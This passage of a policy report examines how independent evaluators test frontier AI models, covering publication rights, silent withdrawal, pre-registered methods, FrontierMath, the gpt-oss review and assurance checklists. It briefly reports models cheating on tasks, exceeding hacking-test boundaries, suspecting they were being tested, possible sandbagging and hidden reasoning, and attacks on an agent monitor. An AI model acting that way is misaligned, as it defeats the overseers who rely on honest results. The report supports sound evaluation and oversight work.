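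OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports. It says its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This would give it less control than the clause it published in 2025. But Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract still defines every output of an unreleased model as confidential, dropping the approval right changes much less than it seems to, because the developer can still block most of the evidence.

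Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the most detailed public account of the newer terms. Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, which the 2025 excerpts do not mention.

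These are real improvements, at least for one evaluator. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each of the four firms. METR chooses its own priorities, but only within one training run and under agreed limits on access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire, which studies the computation inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings. Different jobs call for different access, but not obviously for different publication rights, and a reader who sees the phrase "embedded assessor" can't tell which terms apply.

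*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for security holes, since publishing them early helps attackers. Software researchers have long given companies a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. But a delay that lasted until the problem was fixed would let the developer postpone publication by not fixing it. The developer also doesn't need a delay for findings that attackers can't use, such as a conclusion that the company's monitoring staff ignored most alerts. The evaluator could publish such a finding straight away and leave out how to exploit it.

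### Approving facts instead of the report

METR had already obtained different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. In this pilot, it asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

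Each company gave METR access to its internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies received a courtesy draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

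Suppose a company told METR that its monitoring system read only half of what its agents did. Under an approval clause like OpenAI's from 2025, the company could block the whole report. Under the pilot's terms, it could withhold the figure or have METR publish it without naming the company, but METR could still write that it thought monitoring was weak. If the company withheld the figure, readers would get METR's judgment without the best reason for it. A company that can remove evidence can make a report much less convincing, but it can't make the evaluator say something it doesn't believe.

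OpenAI took part in this pilot in the same half-year that it kept a legal right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could accept the pilot's narrower terms. It may have found them easier to accept in a report about four companies, where the criticisms didn't all have to be about one firm.

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions and influenced the design of the pilot. It told readers only about redactions that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

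METR chose not to describe each company's position separately, which would have let readers compare them, because it needed the companies to take part again. The companies' right of approval did not prevent such descriptions, though leaving out comparisons may have been necessary to get four competitors into one report. But a customer, an employee or a regulator would often like to know which company manages a risk worst, and a company that might come last in a public ranking has a strong reason to improve.

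### Leaving without anyone knowing

METR also gave each company a right to what it calls silent exit, meaning that the company could leave the pilot without the public ever learning it had taken part. The right lasted until the company approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. METR had written the private reports by then, so a company could apparently read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. The company could also still leave while it negotiated over which facts to disclose, and METR would have known that it might do so if pushed too hard.

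Four companies appear in the published report. Nobody outside can tell from it whether a fifth started and left.

Suppose evaluators carry out ten evaluations, and four have adverse results. Two of the developers with adverse results withdraw silently. Even though every published report is accurate and unaltered, readers see eight reports, two of them adverse, and calculate a share of 25%, when the true share is 40%.

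If the developers must disclose that they took part, readers know that ten evaluations started and that two never produced a report, but not what those two found. If two of the eight published reports were adverse, the true share of adverse evaluations is 20% if neither withdrawn evaluation was adverse and 40% if both were. In general, if N evaluations start, W end in withdrawal and A of the published ones are adverse, the true share lies between A/N and (A + W)/N. The range widens as more developers withdraw. With five withdrawals out of ten, it would span 50 percentage points, so disclosing participation is no substitute for publishing a report.

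Disclosing withdrawals is still far better than silence. A reader who knows that developers can withdraw silently, but not how many did, can't put any useful limit on the true share of adverse results. If eight more developers had left after adverse results, for example, the share would be 10 in 16, or about 63%, and the reader would see the same eight reports. Disclosure also gives developers less to gain by leaving, because people will tend to suspect that a company that withdrew had something to hide. A company with a moderately bad report may therefore prefer to publish it.

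The bias depends on why developers withdraw. If two of the ten had left for unrelated reasons, such as lack of staff, the published reports would on average still show 40%. This suggests a compromise in which a company can withdraw silently until testing starts, but not once it could know the results. The company could consider an evaluation without embarrassment and would lose only the ability to hide a bad result.

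The argument for silent exit is that companies wouldn't join without it. Developers already know a lot about their own models, so those that expect adverse results can decline an evaluation at the start without anyone learning of it. Suppose that only five of the ten developers would take part if they couldn't leave quietly, and that the four with adverse results are all among the five that refuse. The public would then read five reassuring reports and calculate that 0% of developers had adverse results, which is further from the true share of 40% than the 25% they would calculate with silent exit. The public would also not see the two adverse reports that are published when silent exit is allowed, and the two companies that left would not receive private findings they might have used to fix the problems.

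The pilot offers some support for this argument. Four of the largest developers joined and, according to METR, allowed more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. But METR didn't make the same offer without the exit right, so nobody knows whether any of the four would have refused. The argument also seems weaker now than it was in February 2026. OpenAI named its four embedded assessors when it announced their agreements in November, and Apollo has said it will publish two reports, so people will notice if they don't appear. But OpenAI accepted this after a serious security incident and under political pressure, and a company in a more comfortable position might not.

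Evaluators should also be able to withdraw, and say so publicly, if they can't get the access they need. Otherwise, their names may lend credibility to a test they no longer trust. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter in September 2026 asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Unless evaluators have that protection, a developer could respond to a critical report by ending the agreement early or not offering another.

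### What published standards and laws require

Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard, AEF-1, at its public launch, according to the event page for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 sets out minimum operating conditions and lists questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, but it has no legal force and their adoption doesn't bind the developers they work with.

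SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for access to models both as the public will use them and without safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so they can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio states whether redactions affect its conclusions. When it considers public disclosure appropriate, it also publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary.

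These terms are incompatible with an unlimited approval right. An evaluator that follows them should refuse such a clause, or at least tell readers that it accepted one. SecureBio got only four days with Astra, which fell short of the standard, so it ran a smaller assessment and disclosed the shortfall. The disclosure let readers judge the result but didn't get SecureBio more time. So far, a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can look for another evaluator or do without. Finding another would be harder if most good evaluators refused unacceptable terms together.

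The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts the duty on the developer. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reads the Code as also requiring adequate access, information and time for these evaluators, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An evaluator could usefully cite that reading when negotiating over a four-day test.

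But companies choose whether to sign the Code, which is presumably why NPR describes external evaluation under the EU's AI Act as recommended, not required. A duty to give evaluators access and time also doesn't give them a right to publish. A signatory could arrange a thorough external evaluation and still negotiate a contract that lets the company decide what to make public.

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this duty to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a certain amount of computing power. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an auditor every year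 and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they have published. Developers may restrict note-taking, impose confidentiality requirements and make the auditor read the materials on their premises.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it, even if it is unfavourable, along with a high-level summary of the findings. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full version while a frontier model remains in use and for five years afterwards. This is close to the narrow clause a good private contract would contain.

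But the developer makes the redactions and publishes the summary, and the Act gives the auditor no separate right to publish its own version. A misleading summary could break another part of the law, which forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its safety framework. It is less clear who would catch an excessive redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy, although the Act also anticipates that they may sometimes hold an unredacted one. Excessive redactions would be easier to challenge under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, in which a regulator could get the full report.

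The Illinois audit is also narrower than most of METR's or SecureBio's evaluations. The auditor checks whether the developer met the Act's requirements, one of which is that developers follow their own safety frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that companies have to show that they meet their own standards. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so an evaluator that wants to test one still depends on the contract it can negotiate.

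The law makes it harder, but not impossible, for an evaluator to leave without the public knowing. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It could hardly leave out an evaluator whose tests it had used, but it is less clear whether it would have to mention one who left halfway through. The duty also may not cover a study of internal agents like METR's pilot, which wasn't tied to any release. The audit rules have a similar gap. The developer's duty to publish begins when it receives the auditor's report, and the rules don't cover a developer that dismisses an auditor before then and hires another. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they had engaged during the year would close that gap.

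Other American legislators have considered similar duties. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement as part of its RAISE Act, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Until such a law passes or the Illinois duty begins in 2028, American evaluators have to get their publication rights from the developers.

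## Choosing questions and methods with the developer's technical help

After both sides sign an agreement, the evaluator has to decide what to test and how. It can use what the developer's engineers know and still control the design if it writes down its question and method before asking for their advice, and decides on each suggestion before it has any results.

### Writing down the method before asking for advice

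*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, and state what the definition leaves out, before they develop or run anything. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network on the science of testing AI whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Kenya. Its guidance is mainly about tests that a computer grades, but the same order makes sense for most evaluations.

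For the evaluator with 40 practice networks, "Can the model hack?" is too vague to answer. A better question is whether the model, with its safeguards off and $200 of computing per network, can break into at least half of 40 small-company networks that nobody is defending. Because the question specifies undefended networks, a developer who later complains that they are unrealistic is objecting to the question. The evaluator can respond by stating the limitation or adding defended networks, and has no reason to delete ten results.

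Next, the evaluator writes the protocol, which covers the test items, the instructions to the model, its tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. It should include rules for interpreting the results, such as what to conclude if the model gets into 19 networks and whether to count an attempt in which the model cheated. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. If the evaluator chooses the rule on cheating after seeing both numbers, the developer will probably prefer one of them.

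Only then does the evaluator show the developer the protocol, without the test items if they are secret, and ask what would make the result wrong. This is a narrower request than asking how to test the model, and it is more likely to produce a list of faults than a new design. In the example, the record of what followed might look like this:

| Developer's suggestion | What the evaluator finds | Decision |
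|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit on answer length | In trial runs, answers stop in the middle of a command | Accept |
| Use the developer's harness | The model gets into more networks in a trial on spare ones | Use it, and also report results from the evaluator's own harness |
| Leave out ten undefended networks | The question is about undefended networks | Decline, and state the limitation |
| Count a break-in only if the model explained its plan first | An attacker doesn't need the explanation | Decline |

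The evaluator should accept a developer's suggestion if the evaluator can check the facts behind it and the change helps answer the original question. A suggestion that changes the question may still be worth a separate test. The evaluator should try out changes on spare test items, because repeatedly adjusting the setup on the items used in the actual evaluation may produce a setup that only works on those items.

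The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a protocol to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Recording who proposed each change would also help, because a reader could then see, for example, that the developer proposed nine changes and that all the ones the evaluator accepted lowered the score. The evaluator completes this record before running the test. Suggestions that arrive after the results need stricter treatment, because by then everyone knows whether they raise or lower the score.

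### Where knowledge of the system matters

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives an example of a setting that an outsider could easily miss. On OpenAI's own practice networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a task gets longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

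Limits on time and computing can matter just as much. The UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do. The developer can tell the evaluator what limits the system has and what a run costs, but the evaluator should base the budget on what a plausible attacker would spend.

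Filters are another common problem. Developers often run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests before they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. An evaluator who doesn't know about these filters can mistake a blocked prompt for a failure by the model. The developer can say which filters are on and switch them off. But if the evaluation is testing how safe the released product is, the filters should stay on, and blocked prompts are part of the result.

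The developer may also know about faults in a particular version, for instance that a checkpoint garbles its commands when it uses a certain tool. The evaluator can test for that fault once told about it. A fault that appears only in the developer's own records is harder to deal with, because the evaluator has to verify it in other ways.

Some of the developer's advice concerns safety more than accuracy. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the boundaries of a hacking test. The testers' configurations and controls had not been enough for the abilities of recent models. An evaluator that wants to turn off a model's safeguards has good reason to let the developer's security staff look for flaws in its closed test environment first.

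### Whether OpenAI's guidance narrows the choice of method

OpenAI's playbook recommends choosing a test setup that suits the claim the evaluator wants to make. It recommends measuring a model's capabilities with the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have, and testing safeguards with the strongest credible attack. For comparisons between models, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them. It also recommends checking for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, answers the model has already seen, and deliberate underperformance.

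An independent evaluator might have given most of this advice, and much of it tends to raise scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Higher scores conflict with a developer's interest in appearing safe, though not with its interest in selling a capable model.

OpenAI asks evaluators who test the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, as a "common floor". This is the request most likely to restrict evaluators, but it only adds a run and doesn't prevent them from running any other test. OpenAI also approves of METR's practice of using the same few harnesses for every model it compares. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, it had a setup guide for Codex but still used its own suite of tasks.

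The request could still narrow the choice in practice. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and an evaluator with that little time may have to drop one of its own tests to fit in the baseline. OpenAI doesn't say that access depends on following its guidance, but evaluators who hope to test the next model may follow it to avoid risking their access. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Anyone can inspect Codex's open-source code, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than a competitor's. An evaluator comparing companies would do better to use several harnesses and report all the results.

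The playbook also leaves out a large part of the field. It doesn't try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's behavioural tendencies, as stated in a footnote. An evaluator studying whether a model lies shouldn't assume the harness that produces the highest scores is the right one, since it may also change the behaviour being studied.

### Which claims each level of access can support

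Good advice from a developer can't make up for access the evaluator doesn't have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. The paper treats raw reasoning and helpful-only versions of the model as black-box access, so even its lowest level is fairly generous.

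| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can reasonably claim |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including raw reasoning, a helpful-only version and control of the filters; basic information; at least 20 working days | The model did these things under this setup, and the tests found no other obvious danger |
| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each word, and details of the developer's own tests | The ability probably isn't just below the surface, because further training failed to bring it out |
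| AL3 | Also full access to the computation inside the model, full internal test reports, and more than 20 working days | The strongest available case that the model lacks the ability and isn't hiding it |

The evaluator's level of access matters most when a test finds nothing. A model that breaks into a network has the ability, whatever access the evaluator had, but when a model fails, the evaluator has to rule out explanations other than a lack of ability. At AL1, the evaluator can only keep trying different prompts. At AL2, the evaluator can also train the model a little further on hacking tasks to see whether the ability appears, and check how likely the model was to choose the right next step, which shows whether it came close.

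A model's raw reasoning can change how evaluators interpret its answers, even when the answers look fine. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. It answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers.

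As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Some evaluations fall short even of AL1, the lowest access level, such as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which lasted about a week or less. Charnock and colleagues also warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For example, an evaluator that can't look inside the model may miss a hidden trigger for bad behaviour even after reading everything about the training data.

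### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI designed the experiment for the gpt-oss review with advice from outsiders. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking puzzles. They wanted to know whether this training could bring the model up to the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls High.

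According to METR (2025), OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's preliminary results were for a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments with the reviewers' recommendations in mind, so the advice came early enough to change the design.

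OpenAI limited the advice to recommendations that concerned drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI didn't ask it about attackers with more resources than the paper assumed.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's ProtocolQA score seemed likely to determine whether OpenAI would classify the model as High.

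OpenAI adopted much of the advice. It reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA after finding that the earlier version had overestimated performance. It trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors and separated refusals from real failures. In the model card it published with gpt-oss, OpenAI also describes a new troubleshooting test based on 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online.

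In the card, OpenAI explains why it declined three recommendations from its reviewers. The first was to score the model's best of several attempts on every test. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little benefit from doing it for the rest. The second was to check whether the open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little. The third was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought removing it would leave a major gap.

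OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The difference is probably the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists it as done, while METR calls it partially addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

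This gap affects how much readers can rely on the rest. OpenAI may have been right to keep ProtocolQA, but ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 remained below the experts. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether keeping it made a High classification harder to reach. Readers also can't compare the method in detail before and after the review. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper, but removed this at OpenAI's request because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

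Even a review without such limits would give a different assurance from an evaluator's own test, because a reviewer can establish that a plan is sensible but has to trust that the developer carried it out properly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that when outsiders rerun a test, they often find mistakes in the original code, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording.

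SecureBio ran its own biology tests on a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous. It found that this version generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest comparable open model that it knew of, but worse than o3. SecureBio's results could have contradicted OpenAI's scores, but SecureBio couldn't know whether a more skilled attacker would have trained the model better. That was the question for the methodology reviewers. OpenAI was right to use both outside testing and methodology review, because they covered different weaknesses.

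### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer can also gain influence over a test by paying for it and seeing the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reports. Around the same time, Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark. In January a user of the forum LessWrong complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about the funding.

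Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see them and their solutions, except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

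The contract allowed Epoch to disclose more than it did. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, first replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and that the funder had access to the data. Epoch later added that it had been allowed to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and that its employees had publicly called FrontierMath "strongly held out". Critics on LessWrong pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can test many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, which it couldn't do if it saw only one final score from an outside evaluator.

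The held-out set was meant to resolve such doubts. OpenAI would receive the set's 50 problems but not their solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would suggest its developer had benefited from access. But the set wasn't ready when people began to ask about it. Besiroglu's reply described it as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it and hadn't independently verified the 25% score. He personally believed the score was genuine.

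In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that the model version and the set of problems had changed since December. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Glazer said OpenAI's results used drastically longer reasoning time than users get. These differences could explain the gap without any misuse of the problems.

Later results from the held-out problems are mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the hardest problems in the benchmark. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 that Epoch used, and the other 20 were held out. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of which were held out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. But the numbers are small, and the held-out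 problems may have been easier.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also gives the exact instructions and limits for each test, so a developer that reports a different score can explain what it did differently.

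### Protecting a test and what it costs

Registering the method in advance makes it harder for either side to change the rules once they know the results. The evaluator can publish the protocol or, if that would reveal too much, leave a dated copy with somebody both sides trust. Similarly, METR suggests that developers could share updated risk thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. Registration reduces flexibility, which matters because an evaluator may discover halfway through that a test is broken. The evaluator should be free to depart from the plan as long as it says so and, where possible, also reports the result under the original plan.

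Keeping test items private prevents developers from training on them. SecureBio keeps one set that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on its other tests. Its tests also contain canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. But running a private test on a developer's servers means sending the developer the questions, so the evaluator needs an assurance that the developer won't keep them. OpenAI says it has offered testers zero data retention where they needed it.

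Keeping a test private also means fewer people can find its mistakes. In June 2026, more than a year and a half after announcing FrontierMath, Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Public tests contain errors too, and nobody knows how much sooner outsiders would have caught these. Still, an evaluator with a private test should probably pay independent experts to check it, though small organisations may not be able to afford this.

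SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't identify particular tasks and improve the model on them. This also takes away the developer's best chance to help, because an engineer who sees only a score of six out of 40 can't notice that the model's answers stop in the middle of a command. The evaluator could instead show the developer full transcripts for a few randomly chosen tasks and then retire those tasks. The developer could then find a fault that affects many tasks, although the evaluator would have to keep writing replacements.

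When the evaluator and developer disagree about settings, the evaluator can run the test under both. This may double the cost, and a short testing period may not leave time for it. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand which result to rely on. For a dangerous ability, that should usually be the higher score, provided the evaluator can reproduce it and a plausible attacker could use the same setup. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch could have measured how much of the gap between 25% and 10% came from the settings if it had been able to run the December version of o3 on the same problems under both its own settings and OpenAI's.

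## Checking information that only the developer holds

Even an evaluator that controls its own tests has to rely on facts it can't observe. For example, if it reads a model's raw reasoning for signs of deception, it needs to know whether the developer trained the model to keep such signs out. The developer's answer is evidence, but its strength depends on how the developer found out and whether anyone would notice if the answer were wrong.

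### From a bare statement to direct access

Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that its monitoring program read every session its internal agents ran in June. The evaluator could ask for better support, roughly in this order from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | A claim to test | The writer may be guessing, or may have only some of the agents in mind |
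| Attestation (a formal statement) by a named official | The official would take the blame for an error, so has a reason to check | An honest official may repeat a colleague's mistake |
| Documents | Staff often wrote them before they knew an evaluator would ask | A team switched the monitor off for a week and nobody wrote it down |
| Interviews with several staff | Somebody may remember that week | Everyone may share the same false belief, or the person who knows may be afraid to speak |
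| A sample chosen by the evaluator | The evaluator sees sessions that nobody would have volunteered | Rare failures, and sessions missing from the list it draws from |
| Direct access | The evaluator can search the systems and follow up anything odd | Events that nobody logged, systems it doesn't know about, and its own misreadings |

The order isn't strict. For example, a settings file from June is better evidence than interviews with three people who joined in July. These kinds of evidence fail in different ways, so an evaluator often learns more from combining two of them than from examining one very thoroughly.

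Direct access can reveal things that the company's staff don't know and so can't attest to. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had discovered new vulnerabilities.

Direct access helps the evaluator more than it helps the public. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their October assessment, but after Anthropic's redactions most people can't judge how convincing the data was (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, Mother Jones, 2026). Readers have to trust the evaluator's statement instead of the developer's, which is an improvement if the evaluator has less reason to mislead them.

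### METR's assurance checklist

METR made attestation a formal part of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. This inference would have been weak if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, or if the model could do its important thinking without writing it down. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

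METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic soon afterwards and printed it in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It asks the developer to say whether it can confirm each assumption and to explain briefly why. The main assumptions are:

- The developer did no training that would silently reduce a relevant ability.
- Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and monitoring that should have detected this was running.
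- METR can see the model's original reasoning. The developer did not train the model to make its reasoning acceptable to people, or penalise it for reasoning about deception or cheating.
- The model does not do enough computation between one written token and the next to reason about anything complex.
- METR's access is good enough to get performance comparable to the best the company has seen, and the company has not kept back any special tools or settings.
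- The developer knows of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

Each assumption supports a particular step in the evaluator's argument. If the developer penalised the model for writing about cheating, a transcript that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence that the model is honest. If the developer withheld a better harness, a low score may only show that METR's setup was poor.

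Precise questions also force the developer to find things out. A company can truthfully write that it is "not aware of any problems" without having looked for them. Some of METR's items allow this, because the developer only has to say whether it knows of a reason for concern. The item on underperformance is better, since the developer also has to confirm that it ran monitoring that should have caught the behaviour.

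METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees see the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Readers outside Anthropic had no such opportunity, because METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions the company had confirmed.

### The answer that changed

Anthropic argued in its report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument relied partly on the models being unable to hide their reasoning on complex tasks. In the checklist, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

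This seems to have been an honest mistake, and a more senior signatory would probably not have caught it. The correction also mattered to the argument, because METR's main disagreement with the final report was that the model might have learned not to mention bad motives in its reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. That possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence, but METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model wasn't very capable.

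Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of material for this review: the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also explained how it had estimated the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) from one model to the next, but METR could not verify the figures directly. These figures mattered because they helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability.

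METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. This is a good design because those employees can't simply repeat the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee may easily not know about another team's training run.

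The discussion improved Anthropic's report before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR disclosed the earlier numbers, so readers could tell that the first draft of Anthropic's argument had been weaker.

### How the reviews changed in 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version of 11 February, and a companion METR review covers a revised version from 3 March. METR found that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped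 in some places.

It was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere that five participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and that it then went back to them.

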